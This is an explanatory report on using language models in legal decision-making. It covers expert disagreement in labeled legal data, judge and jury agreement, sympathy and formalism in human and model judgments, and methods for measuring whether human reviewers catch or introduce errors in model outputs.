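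The last dispute is harder to settle. Article 1219 lets one party to a contract refuse to perform if the other party's failure to perform is serious enough. A court wrote that a company had not shown that it was permanently without electricity, so its complete refusal to perform was unjustified. The stricter expert answered no, but the lenient expert thought the court was testing whether the failure was serious enough, and the adjudicator agreed. Both answers seem defensible, because the court's sentence both finds a fact and applies a rule.

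Floro and colleagues connect such cases to Hart's distinction between core and penumbra. In a clear case, a court can simply say that the rule applies. In a borderline case, it has to go through the facts first, so the sentence that decides the point reads like a finding of fact. This plausibly explains why experts struggle to separate fact from law, but the researchers caution that their data are consistent with the explanation and do not prove it. Some of the disputes, like the one over who was speaking, look more like slips.

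### Do the model's errors fall on the disputed cases?

The title of the French study says that they do. Its best system was an ensemble, in which a further program weighed together the answers of four small models. The ensemble made 66 false positives, answering that a passage applied the article when the reference answer was no. Of these, 45 (68%) were on disputed pairs, although only a third of all pairs were disputed.

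That comparison exaggerates the effect. A false positive can only occur where the reference answer is no, and the adjudicator answered no to nearly every disputed pair. As a result, 314 of the 565 pairs whose reference answer is no (56%) were disputed. Of the 66 false positives, 45 fell on disputed pairs, compared with about 37 expected if they had been spread at random over the 565.

The ensemble wrongly said yes to 14.3% of the disputed noes and 8.4% of the agreed ones. Floro and colleagues compare the two with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of an error on a disputed pair by the odds on an agreed pair:

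odds ratio = (45 / 269) / (21 / 230) = 1.83

A ratio of 1 would mean that disagreement between the experts made no difference. The ratio ranged from 1.28 to 2.91 for the nine individual models that the researchers trained on the task, and it was statistically significant for seven of them and for the ensemble. The ratios barely changed when the researchers accounted for the length of the texts and the words they shared. So false positives are concentrated on disputed cases, though much less than a reader might infer from "two-thirds".

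False positives were also the smaller part of the problem. The ensemble missed 172 passages that did apply the article, and almost all of these were passages on which both experts had said yes. Adding up both kinds of error gives a different picture:

| | Pairs | False positives | Missed applications | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts agreed** | 676 | 21 | 161 | 182 (27%) |
| **Experts disagreed** | 339 | 45 | 11 | 56 (17%) |

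By this count, the ensemble did better on the disputed pairs. That is weak evidence of skill, since a program that always answered "no" would have been right on 93% of them. But the count matters for planning a review, because a perfect reviewer who saw only the disputed pairs would have caught 56 of the 238 errors and missed the other 182, which were on passages that both experts agreed on.

The ensemble's confidence was unreliable on disputed pairs. Among pairs it scored between 0.8 and 0.9, the reference answer was yes for 98% of agreed pairs but only 38% of disputed ones. Much of this gap arises because the adjudicator often answered no, but the score would still have misled a reviewer who relied on it.

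One reason not to apply these numbers directly to a court's own system is that the models were small and anyone can download them. Those in the ensemble had at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest the researchers tested had 70 billion. None was a leading commercial model, even by 2025 standards.

The researchers had also selected for difficult cases. They gave 40,566 candidate pairs to o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, told it to answer no if it had any doubt, and chose the 1,015 pairs from the 4,206 it accepted. Every pair the experts labeled no in the final set is therefore one that o3 got wrong. The experts also labeled 100 of the rejected pairs to check the filter. They disagreed on two, and none of the 100 applied the article. If both samples were typical, experts would disagree on about 5% of the original candidates, rather than 33%. A court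 would need a random sample of its own cases to estimate how many are disputed.

The experts could also open the full judgment, while the models were given only the passage and the article. The models might make fewer errors about who was speaking if they were also given the preceding paragraph.

### Texts that divide the models

Newer and larger models have trouble with many of the same texts as people do, at least in political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labeling tasks from 14 published studies, with 100 texts from each. The texts included UN speeches, party manifestos and World Bank loan conditions. The three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 models each labeled every text independently, using the same written instructions. The models ranged from the small Mistral 7B of 2024 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

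Apart from Mistral 7B, the models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also disagreed among themselves much more on texts on which the researchers disagreed. The team measured the models' disagreement on each text as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that answered yes. This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 for texts on which the researchers were unanimous and 0.250 for the others.

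The researchers were not specialists in all 14 subjects, so they recruited five political science PhDs who worked on the topics of two of the studies. For each study, these experts labeled the 10 texts on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they disagreed most. Pairs of experts agreed 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The drop is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the experts labeled only 40 texts, all from the two extremes. Disagreement between models could therefore be used to choose cases for review.

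Disagreement between untrained readers was much less useful. Nakamura and colleagues also paid 165 crowd workers to label 20 texts each. On the texts that the experts labeled, pairs of crowd workers agreed 60% of the time where the models agreed and 66% where the models were divided. They disagreed too often on the easy texts for their answers to help find the hard ones. Across all 14 studies, the crowd workers disagreed more on texts that divided the models, but they agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

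Some of the disagreement came from poor instructions. In one task, the researchers sorted the advice that American officials gave during Cold War crises. Their agreement was poor, about 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two people. They then wrote clearer definitions, listed what to include and exclude, and explained how to handle mixed cases. Their agreement on the same texts rose to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed with them more, but Mistral 7B and another small model did worse with the longer instructions.

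None of these texts were court files, so the percentages may not carry over to law. The general pattern probably does, because classifying cases also means putting texts into categories under written rules, and an unclear rule is a problem for everyone who has to apply it. Unlike political scientists, who can rewrite a category until readers agree on it, a court can't rewrite a statute, but it can tell its staff how to handle a question that keeps coming up.

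Legal answers also depend more on rules that the text doesn't mention. In the consumer credit case, two models that have learned only the Civil Code article would probably both answer yes. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence that a legal case is easy, though disagreement is still a decent sign that a case is hard.

### Split votes and split readers

Some courts publish their judges' disagreements, which saves researchers the cost of hiring experts. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected the votes of judges at the European Court of Human Rights on 17,604 claims that a country had violated a particular article of the human rights convention. The judges split on about 7% of these claims.

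The researchers then trained LegalBERT, a small language model that predates chatbots, to predict whether the court would find a violation. Its F1 score, which combines the share of violations it caught with the share of its reported violations that were correct, was 69.3 on unanimous questions and 53.7 on split ones. Among split questions, though, it did no worse on close votes than on lopsided ones. The court usually decides such cases in panels of seven, and about 60% of the split votes in those panels had a single dissenter. The model's predicted probabilities also matched the judges' vote shares poorly.

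Published votes are an imperfect substitute for independent labels. Judges discuss a case before they vote, and one who has doubts may still join the majority, so the 7% probably understates how often they would have disagreed if each had decided alone. The votes do offer some clues about why judges disagree. For example, judges were somewhat more divided when the applicant was a vulnerable person. The convention doesn't define vulnerability, and the judges don't explain how they identify it.

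Current models can identify to some extent which questions divide people, if the answer format lets them indicate it. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, asked three people to read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answer 14 questions about each, such as whether it relied on the text of a law or on its purpose. One reader had an undergraduate degree in legal studies and the other two were still studying law, so they were closer to law students than to experts. For each question, they could choose one of two opposing views or "hard to say." Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for three readers, was 0.474, and the researchers kept all three answers instead of settling on one.

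The three readers either all agreed (3–0), split two to one (2–1), or each gave a different answer (1–1–1). All ten models in the study, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, chose "hard to say" more often on 2–1 questions than on 3–0 questions, and most often on 1–1–1 questions. The topics that were hard for the readers were also hard for the models. On whether an opinion favored treating everyone identically or correcting for disadvantage, pairs of readers agreed only 51% of the time, and the models agreed with readers 48% of the time.

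This result is more encouraging than the French ensemble's misplaced confidence, and it suggests that a court should let a model answer "hard to say" instead of forcing a yes or no. But in a 1–1–1 split among the three options, one reader has always chosen "hard to say," perhaps often because the opinion barely touched on the subject. The models may be detecting that an opinion barely covers a subject, which is easier than detecting that a legal question is open. The questions were also about how a judge reasons, not about who should win.

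### A wrong answer or an open question

When a model's answer differs from the reference answer on a disputed case, scores alone can't show whether the model made a mistake or picked another answer that the law allows.

The reference answer can also be wrong. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, checked a dataset of European human rights cases that Chalkidis and colleagues had published in 2019. The dataset labeled 5,263 cases "no violation", but the court had reached that finding in only 1,143 of them. The court had declared most of the others inadmissible, so it never decided them on the merits. A model that declined to label these cases "no violation" would have been marked wrong even though it was right.

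The best way to tell a mistake from an open question is to have the experts record their answers and then compare their reasons. If one expert changes their answer on learning that a special statute applies, the case had a right answer. If both have seen the same material and still disagree, the law is probably open. The original answers are worth keeping because people also change their answers to defer to a senior colleague or to save time. Namazov and colleagues used a similar process to write guidelines for judging explanations of court outcomes. Four legal experts labeled a few decisions independently, met to discuss their disagreements, revised the guidelines and repeated the process, covering twelve decisions in all.

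A reviewer who knows something the model missed can correct a wrong answer. For example, someone who compared the consumer credit passage with Article 1361 would find the same phrase in both and approve the model's answer of yes, but a lawyer who handles consumer debt would know to look in a different code. The court can easily measure the value of this kind of review by counting the errors that reviewers correct.

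Reviewers may have less of an advantage on the cases that they themselves find difficult. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024), two law PhD candidates who specialized in UK employment law predicted the outcomes of 1,371 employment tribunal cases from short summaries. They marked the predictions in which they had little confidence:

| Share of outcomes predicted correctly | All cases | Low-confidence cases |
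|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | 69% | 48% |
| **GPT-4** | 54% | 47% |
| **T5, a small model trained on past tribunal cases** | 62% | 54% |

The experts' lead over GPT-4, a model from 2023, shrank from 15 percentage points to one, and T5 overtook them. So an expert won't necessarily do better than a model when a case is hard. Expert review may still be useful on hard cases, because the experts in the study worked from summaries written by GPT-4, which sometimes left out details that decided the outcome. A real reviewer would have the whole file.

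When the law doesn't settle a question, a reviewer who overrides the model replaces one defensible answer with another. This can't make the decision more accurate, and the outcome depends on who does the review. In the French study, the lenient expert would have accepted 256 passages that the stricter one would have rejected. A reviewer can still help by making a choice they have the authority to make and giving reasons the losing party can challenge.

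Suppose two research attorneys in Los Angeles disagree about the date of a last payment because one of them overlooked a page. Rereading the file will settle it, and would also catch the error if a model had overlooked the page. Now suppose they disagree about whether a sworn declaration is good enough evidence of the debt. Having one of them check the model's answer would only make the result depend on which attorney did the checking. It would be better for the judges to decide the question once and then change the instructions for both the staff and the model.

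## Comparing the judgments of lawyers and non-lawyers

Two research attorneys can read the same file differently, so a layperson who disagrees with a lawyer is not necessarily wrong. But a court that wants clerks or volunteers to check a model's output needs to know how much legal training changes people's answers, and whether it changes them more in hard cases. The oldest large body of evidence comes from criminal trials, where a judge and a jury hear the same case.

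### Judges and juries

For *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel asked American judges to report on about 3,500 criminal trials. For each trial, the judge recorded the jury's verdict and the verdict that they would have given without a jury. If hung juries are split evenly between acquittal and conviction, the results are:

| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge would have acquitted** | 14% | 3% |
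| **Judge would have convicted** | 19% | 64% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials. Both convicted most of the time, so chance alone would produce about 61% agreement. Correcting for this gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.43, slightly higher than the 0.33 between the two French experts who labeled court passages, though those passages were unusually difficult. When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was nearly always more lenient.

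Legal training can't explain all of the disagreement between judges and juries. Two judges would also disagree about some trials, and the study couldn't measure how often because it had no second judge for each trial. The judge also sometimes knew things that the jury didn't, such as the defendant's criminal record.

Disagreements between judges and juries were concentrated in trials where the evidence was close. Kalven and Zeisel thought doubt about the evidence freed jurors to follow their feelings about the defendant or the law. They also considered whether jurors had failed to understand the evidence, but juries disagreed with judges about as often when the evidence was easy to follow as when it was complicated.

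In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) repeated part of the study using about 300 trials from four places, including Los Angeles. Judges and juries agreed at essentially the same rate as almost fifty years earlier. The researchers asked jurors as well as judges to rate the strength of the evidence. Under either group's ratings, judges were more likely than juries to convict when the evidence was of middling strength.

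A judge and a jury can agree in clear cases and disagree in close ones just because one is stricter. Suppose the judge convicts when at least 85% sure of guilt and the jury when at least 95% sure. They will agree when the evidence makes them both 50% sure or 99% sure, and disagree when it makes them both 90% sure. Neither has misunderstood the case when this happens, because they disagree only about how much doubt is reasonable, and the law doesn't give a number for that.

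So the gap between judges and juries widens in hard cases, at least when they are hard because the evidence is weak. This may not hold for other tasks. In the political science study, crowd workers agreed less than experts did on the easy texts, but not on the hard ones. Expertise may make the most difference when a question has a right answer.

### Sympathy and politics

Trials differ in too many ways for researchers to tell what influenced the judge or the jury. In an experiment, they can change one fact and keep everything else the same.

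Katz, in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, gave four short cases to 300 laypeople and a similar set-up to 339 legal practitioners. Each case depended on an ambiguous rule. In one, someone had left plastic water dispensers outdoors, and participants had to decide whether this was "littering" under a definition that Katz supplied. Some participants read that the water was for hikers and others that it was for drug smugglers, although the definition did not depend on who would drink it.

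Laypeople favored the more sympathetic party in all four cases, and practitioners did so in two. This suggests that legal training or experience makes people somewhat less influenced by sympathy, but the comparison is rough because Katz ran the two studies separately. An effect that reaches statistical significance in one group but not in the other may also be of similar size in both. Katz also included no easy cases, so the results can't show whether the gap between laypeople and practitioners grows as the law becomes less clear.

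Everyone had the text of the rule, so ignorance of it does not explain the laypeople's mistakes. Lawyers and laypeople seem to have differed in how well they kept an irrelevant fact from influencing their reading. Katz told some participants to focus on the plain meaning of the words, some to ask what the drafter intended, and others to look for the most reasonable policy. Among both lawyers and laypeople, sympathy had less influence on those told to focus on plain meaning.

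Sympathy can influence judges too. Katz describes an experiment by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) in which judges decided whether an immigrant who pasted a fake visa into a genuine passport had forged an identification document. Some judges read that he had come to track down a thief for a drug cartel, and others read that he had come to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant. His reasons influenced the judges' answers. Those reasons might matter at sentencing, but they have no bearing on whether the document is a forgery.

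Political outlook seems to affect experts' legal judgments less than other people's. Kahan and colleagues (2016) tested this in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, using two ambiguous statutes. According to Katz's summary, laypeople and law students read the statutes in favor of people who shared their politics, while lawyers and judges did not. The judges were divided over issues such as climate change and marijuana, much as the public was, but these divisions did not show up in their reading of the statutes. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to professional judgment, a trained sense of what matters in a legal problem, which Llewellyn had called "situation sense."

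It is a little surprising that judges can set aside their politics but not their sympathy. The reason may be that every lawyer knows it is improper to decide cases along political lines, while sympathy for a sick child can feel like ordinary fairness. The studies also used different cases and participants, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

The results for law students suggest that legal training doesn't always have the same effect. The students who judged the war-crimes appeal followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while those in Kahan's study were influenced by their politics. A court that wants reviewers who read statutes neutrally may therefore do better with experienced practitioners than with people who have just learned the doctrine.

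### When law and fairness conflict

Katz's vignettes had an ambiguous rule and an irrelevant fact. A different problem arises when a clear rule leads to a result that seems unjust, as the damages cap may have done in the car accident case.

Katz and Zamir studied this conflict in six experiments with laypeople, legal professionals (including judges) and three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiments produced about 50,000 decisions. The researchers told some decision-makers to follow the law and others to decide on the basis of justice.

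People gave weight to both law and justice, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. When told to do justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

Suppose a benefits office must reject any application that arrives after Friday, and someone applies on Monday because they spent the week in intensive care. A person told to follow the law may feel torn or look for an exception, and some people will grant the application. The same person, if told to do justice, may still worry about fairness to those who met the deadline. A model that behaves as Katz and Zamir describe would reject the application if told to follow the law and grant it if told to do justice, with little sign that the competing concern affected either decision.

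This means that a line in the instructions can decide a court case, and that "formalist" only partly describes the models, since they abandon the rules as readily as they apply them.

Katz and Zamir also tried several ways of making the models less rigid. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents influenced people but had little effect on the models. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties helped somewhat, as did asking them to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding the case themselves. Even then, the models remained far more rigid than people.

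Posner, whose experiment with Saran found that sympathy didn't affect GPT-4o's decisions, offers one possible explanation for why the models don't balance legal rules and sympathy. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he pointed out that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judicial opinions. Some evidence suggests that this story is incomplete. The practitioners in Katz's study were swayed by sympathy even when their written reasons didn't mention the facts that made one party sympathetic. The judges in the war-crimes appeal also left the defendant's character out of their reasons. Models that learn from such texts are trained on the rule and the result, but not on the sympathy that may have influenced the decision.

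This fits the finding that models become less formalist when asked to predict what a judge would do, so they have probably learned something about how judges depart from rules, but don't use it when told to decide.

The official story can't explain why the models drop the rules when asked to do justice. A likelier reason is that developers train models to follow instructions, and a model may take "decide according to justice" as the whole task. People find it harder to separate rules from justice. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, studied how people's moral views about outcomes and states of mind shape their reading of rules. Someone who thinks an outcome is wrong may read the rule differently even if no one asks them to consider morality. These explanations for the models' behavior are plausible, but no experiment has isolated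 either one.

GPT-4o was similarly rigid in contract disputes. *AI and the Law*, Bar-Ilan University's summary of Katz's research, describes experiments in which one party to a contract faces genuine hardship. People sometimes waived their rights or even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

The models also varied much less than people did in how they decided the same case. This consistency is a drawback when a model is wrong about a certain type of case, because it will get nearly all such cases wrong, whereas a group of human judges would probably get some right.

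All three models are now old, and newer ones may be different. *JusticeAxis* (2026) measures whether a model's judgment is closest to a reference judgment, to a rigid application of the rule, or to discretion without a legal basis:

| | Reference judgment | Rigid | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 66% | 12% | 22% |
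| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 34% | 20% | 45% |

Claude Sonnet 5 still erred more often by being too rigid, but the three models with downloadable weights mostly erred by being too flexible. So it's unsafe to assume that every current model is too formalist, and a court that runs a downloadable model on its own computers may have the opposite problem. The benchmark doesn't settle whether newer models balance law and justice as people do, because it treats one judgment in each case as the best, while Katz and Zamir were interested in cases where no single answer is demonstrably correct.

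### Whose judgment do the models resemble?

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) found that most models answered one contract problem more like laypeople than lawyers, which might be unexpected if models are so legalistic.

The problem came from a study by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2020). A company tells a customer, in person and on a flyer, that there is no fee, but the fine print of the contract allows a $2.99 charge for each payment the company processes. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much the customer had consented to the fee, how fair it was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers had asked both laypeople and legally trained people from Harvard and Yale law schools, so Arbel could compare the models' answers with those of both groups.

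Arbel asked eight models to answer as a range of fictional people, each with an age, job, income and political outlook. For each model, the three average ratings give a point in space, and Arbel measured its distance from the laypeople's point and from the lawyers' point:

distance = √[(difference in consent)² + (difference in fairness)² + (difference in enforcement)²]

Five of the eight models were closer to the laypeople. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the lawyers.

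Five of the eight models landed on the lay side, which is weak evidence that models in general resemble laypeople. If each model had an even chance of landing on either side, at least five would land on the lay side 36% of the time. Even within this one problem, the resemblance varied by question. On enforcement, the models' average was close to the laypeople's. On consent, it was about midway between the two groups. On fairness, the models gave lower ratings than laypeople did, which put them closer to the lawyers.

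The result is still compatible with what Katz and Zamir found, because laypeople are also formalists about fine print. In the original study, they saw more consent in the hidden fee than lawyers did and thought a court was more likely to enforce it. Many people seem to believe that a signed contract binds them regardless of what the salesperson said, while lawyers know that a court may refuse to enforce a term that contradicts a sales promise. On this problem, a model that overestimates the power of the written contract will give answers similar to a layperson's.

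Participants in the two studies also had different tasks. Arbel's respondents rated fairness and enforcement separately, so they could call the fee unfair and still expect a court to enforce it. All eight models did this, rating enforcement highest, consent in the middle and fairness lowest, as laypeople did. Katz and Zamir's participants had to reach a single decision, so they had to choose how much weight to give fairness. A model can rate a result as unfair and still give fairness no weight in its decision.

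The fictional identities may also have mattered, since they moved the models' ratings slightly closer to the laypeople's. But asking a model to play a role, such as a lawyer, is an unreliable way to get a particular kind of judgment. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports that when researchers told models to act as the client's attorney in cases about breaking a contract, Claude Opus 4.1 became 24.4 percentage points more inclined to favor a breach, while Gemini 2.5 Pro became 21.0 points less inclined. GPT-5 did not change because it was already at the maximum.

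In two other experiments, Arbel checked whether models reproduce lay reasoning that conflicts with legal textbooks. One was about negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Textbooks emphasize whether a precaution was worth its cost and treat common practice only as evidence of what is reasonable. Laypeople in an earlier study by Jaeger relied mostly on common practice. On a 21-point scale, they rated someone about 5 points more negligent for skipping a precaution that 90% of people take than for skipping one that 10% take. Whether the precaution was cheap enough to be worthwhile changed the ratings by only about 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

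The models also gave more weight to common practice, but both effects were much larger in the models, at 9.7 and 4.4 points. In the other experiment, on consent obtained by lying, people's average consent ratings were 3.7 for one kind of lie and 4.7 for another, while the models' averages were 2.1 and 2.4. Someone who used the models to estimate the public's ratings would have greatly underestimated them.

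### Which laypeople?

A lay answer also depends on which laypeople are asked. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) surveyed 500 people on 25 questions, such as how many minutes a typical traffic stop should take and how many hours a 12-year-old can be left home alone. About half the participants gave a reasonable amount, and the rest gave an ideal one. They then asked 26 models for the reasonable amount, 20 times per question.

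The models' answers generally fell within the range of people's answers but varied less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models also tended to favor the government and corporations more than people did, and their answers were closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues describe these patterns as suggestive and call for more research.

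If the patterns hold, they matter most on questions where people's experiences differ. Patel and colleagues cite scholars who argue that Black and white people may disagree about whether a police stop was reasonable. A model that gives almost the same answer every time would hide that disagreement and could present one group's view as everyone's. A single lawyer's answer has a similar problem, though at least the lawyer's identity is known.

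### When the lay answer counts

When a lawyer and a layperson disagree, the layperson often doesn't know the relevant law. Someone who doesn't know about a filing deadline can't apply it, and can't work out the date from a sense of fairness. A consumer who thinks fine print is always binding may give up a good claim.

Some legal questions depend on what ordinary people think or how they behave. The usual example is whether a defendant took reasonable care, which juries often decide. The judge explains the legal test, and jurors without legal training apply it. This arrangement would make little sense if legal training always improved the answer.

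Arbel discusses *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, in which a television advertisement offered prizes for Pepsi points, apparently including a fighter jet. The judge dismissed the claim because no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement as a real offer. That may well be right, but the judge was estimating how viewers, many of them teenagers, would understand a joke in an advertisement, and a law degree doesn't make someone good at that. Arbel suggests that judges could use models as "a dictionary for reasonableness judgments," to check their intuitions without treating the output as binding.

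One good objection to relying on lay opinion here is that "reasonable" doesn't simply mean "common." If every driver on a road speeds, a court can still find that speeding there is careless. Lay judgments partly allow for this. Patel and colleagues describe an earlier study by Tobia in which people's idea of a reasonable amount fell between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal. For example, someone might expect a building project to run six weeks late, wish for no delay, and call three weeks reasonable.

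The other objection is about authority. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025) summarizes Pruss and Allen's criticism of using language models to find the "ordinary meaning" of a law. They argue that this replaces a judge's decision about what the law is with the combined opinions of the people surveyed, or with a model's guess at those opinions, including any biases. Their criticism is strongest when the question is what a statute means. It is weaker when the law already makes ordinary understanding the test, because the judge then needs some evidence of that understanding beyond their own impression, which is only one person's.

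A survey is a poor substitute for a jury. Jurors hear both sides, see the witnesses and argue with one another before deciding, whereas Patel's participants took less than seven minutes to answer 25 questions and a short questionnaire about themselves. A model's estimate of survey answers is even further removed from a jury's decision.

A legal rule that uses the word "reasonable" does not always call for lay judgment. Patel and colleagues point out that antitrust law forbids "unreasonable" restraints of trade, but courts don't generally decide what that means by asking ordinary people about competition. Someone has to know whether a rule calls for lay judgment, and that is a legal question even when laypeople can make the rest of the decision.

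Experimental jurisprudence uses surveys and experiments to study legal concepts. Tobia (2023), in *Experimental Jurisprudence*, takes up the complaint that the field "simply surveys laypeople." One answer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence*, is that legal philosophers often appeal to intuitions that everyone supposedly shares, so it is worth finding out whether people do share them. Lawyers make a similar claim when they say what "any reasonable person" would think.

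One file can contain both kinds of question, as the hidden fee example shows. A lawyer's answer should count for more on the legal question of whether a court would enforce the fee, though Arbel notes that even lawyers may disagree about whether the practice is legally deceptive. But a lawyer may misjudge whether a customer who saw the flyer would expect to pay the fee, because the lawyer reads fine print more carefully than the customer would.

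When a lawyer and a layperson disagree, it helps to tell the layperson about any rule they may have missed and ask again, as with two experts. If they still disagree, the next question is whether the layperson's view has any legal weight. It has none in deciding whether the four-year limit bars a debt claim, however unfair the result may seem. But if the dispute is about whether a collection letter would mislead an ordinary reader, an expert who overrides the layperson's answer may make the decision worse.

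## Testing whether non-experts can catch the model's errors

When a legal question depends on how an ordinary reader would understand a letter, a layperson's answer is itself evidence. Most checks on a debt file, however, have a right answer that the model either found or missed. A court can measure whether a clerk or volunteer is good enough to do these checks, but how often that person decides cases correctly can be a very misleading measure.

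### Catches and spoiled answers

If a model gets 90% of its decisions right, a reviewer who approves all of them without reading any is also right 90% of the time, but catches no errors. Two measures are more useful than overall accuracy. The catch rate is the share of the model's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and the spoil rate is the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

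In an invented example, a model decides 1,000 cases, each with two possible outcomes, and gets 100 wrong. When the reviewer and the model disagree, the reviewer's answer prevails. A non-expert reviewer is right in 40% of the 100 cases the model got wrong and 90% of the other 900, or 85% overall. An expert is right in 80% of the 100 and 98% of the 900.

| | Model errors left | Right answers spoiled | Total errors |
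|---|---|---|---|
| **No review** | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| **Non-expert** | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| **Expert** | 20 | 18 | 38 |

The non-expert corrects 40 errors and adds 90, so the court would do better with no review at all. More generally, if the model's error rate is *e*, the catch rate is *c* and the spoil rate is *s*:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

Review reduces errors only if the ratio of the catch rate to the spoil rate, *c*/*s*, is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the model's error rate. If the model errs 10% of the time, the catch rate must be more than nine times the spoil rate. The expert meets this condition, with a catch rate 40 times the spoil rate, but the non-expert's is only four times the spoil rate, so non-expert review would add errors.

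As models improve, a reviewer needs a higher ratio of catch rate to spoil rate to do more good than harm. If the model made only 10 errors in 1,000 cases, the catch rate would have to be more than 99 times the spoil rate for review to help. Even this expert would do harm, correcting 8 errors and spoiling about 20 right answers. An expert's rates might change with a better model, but a court can't assume that a reviewer who helped with an old model will help with a new one.

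### When the reviewer and the model make the same mistakes

Suppose instead that the non-expert's errors are independent of the model's. They are still right 85% of the time, and just as often in the cases that the model gets wrong. They would correct 85 of the 100 errors and spoil 135 right answers. That would leave 150 errors, because the reviewer's view always prevails and the final answers are therefore the reviewer's.

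Independent errors make a big difference if the court instead uses the non-expert to decide which files an expert reviews. Suppose every disagreement between the non-expert and the model goes to an expert, who always settles it correctly. With independent errors, the expert gets 220 files and 15 errors remain. With the original non-expert, the expert gets 130 files and 60 errors remain. In those 60 cases, the non-expert and the model gave the same wrong answer, so the files never went to the expert.

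*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats the correlation between a person's errors and a model's as central to whether the two can do better together. The correlation is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both err on exactly the same cases. In the invented example, it is about 0.42 for the non-expert and 0.28 for the expert.

A correlation of 0.42 is realistic, at least outside law. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between people and models on questions about AI safety, compared with 0.60 between two models. So a person was more likely than a second model to notice what the first model missed. Groups of people and the AI were each right less than two-thirds of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% to 79% of the time. However, the researchers' methods for choosing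 between them improved accuracy only slightly.

Non-experts may make the same errors as a model because both miss facts whose importance isn't obvious. *LexPilot* (2026) describes a small test in which 16 Chinese undergraduates read about a civil case for two minutes, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant for advice. The eight law students included 86.6% of the facts that experts considered key to the dispute, and the eight other students included 68.1%. A reviewer who doesn't know that a fact matters probably won't notice if the model leaves it out.

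Agreement with the model can also make a reviewer too confident. Suppose the model and a clerk both rely on a debt buyer's declaration that gives the wrong date for the last payment. The clerk may treat the model's answer as confirmation, though it adds no new evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a stronger model can make a person less accurate when the two rely on much the same clues and the person overlooks the overlap.

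### How to run the test

A court can measure catch and spoil rates by planting known errors in model outputs and asking people to review them. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes such a procedure for scientific work. The testers establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy, and then introduce errors one at a time so that they can tell what a reviewer has caught.

The court should use closed files, so that no planted error can affect a real person. It should also use only files on which experts agree, because in a disputed case the "error" might be an answer that a competent lawyer would defend. Mistakes the model has actually made are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot.

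The results depend heavily on which errors the test includes. If they are all invented citations, anyone who can search a legal database will do well. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries harder to detect. One gave the example of asking a research tool whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The tool might cite a real case but describe conditions that do not appear in it.

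Some of the planted errors should be omissions, because a chatbot can answer the user's question without saying anything false and still leave out something the user needs to know. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), experts criticized chatbots for accepting the user's framing of a problem. Someone who asks how to stop a foreclosure sale may first need to know whether they qualify for an alternative to foreclosure, or whether a delay would give them time to sell the house for more.

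The reviewers should include both experts and non-experts, and nobody should tell them which outputs contain errors. The two groups need the same files, time, tools and pay, or the test may measure effort instead of training. For example, Nakamura and colleagues point out that the crowd workers who did badly in the political science study had less reason to pay attention than the PhD students did.

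Each reviewer should also decide some of the files without seeing the model's answer, and these files should differ between reviewers. This separates two causes of missed errors that otherwise look the same in the results. If non-experts make the same error as the model whether or not they see its answer, they don't know the law or can't find the fact. If they make it only after seeing the answer, they are relying on the model too much, and teaching them the law won't help much.

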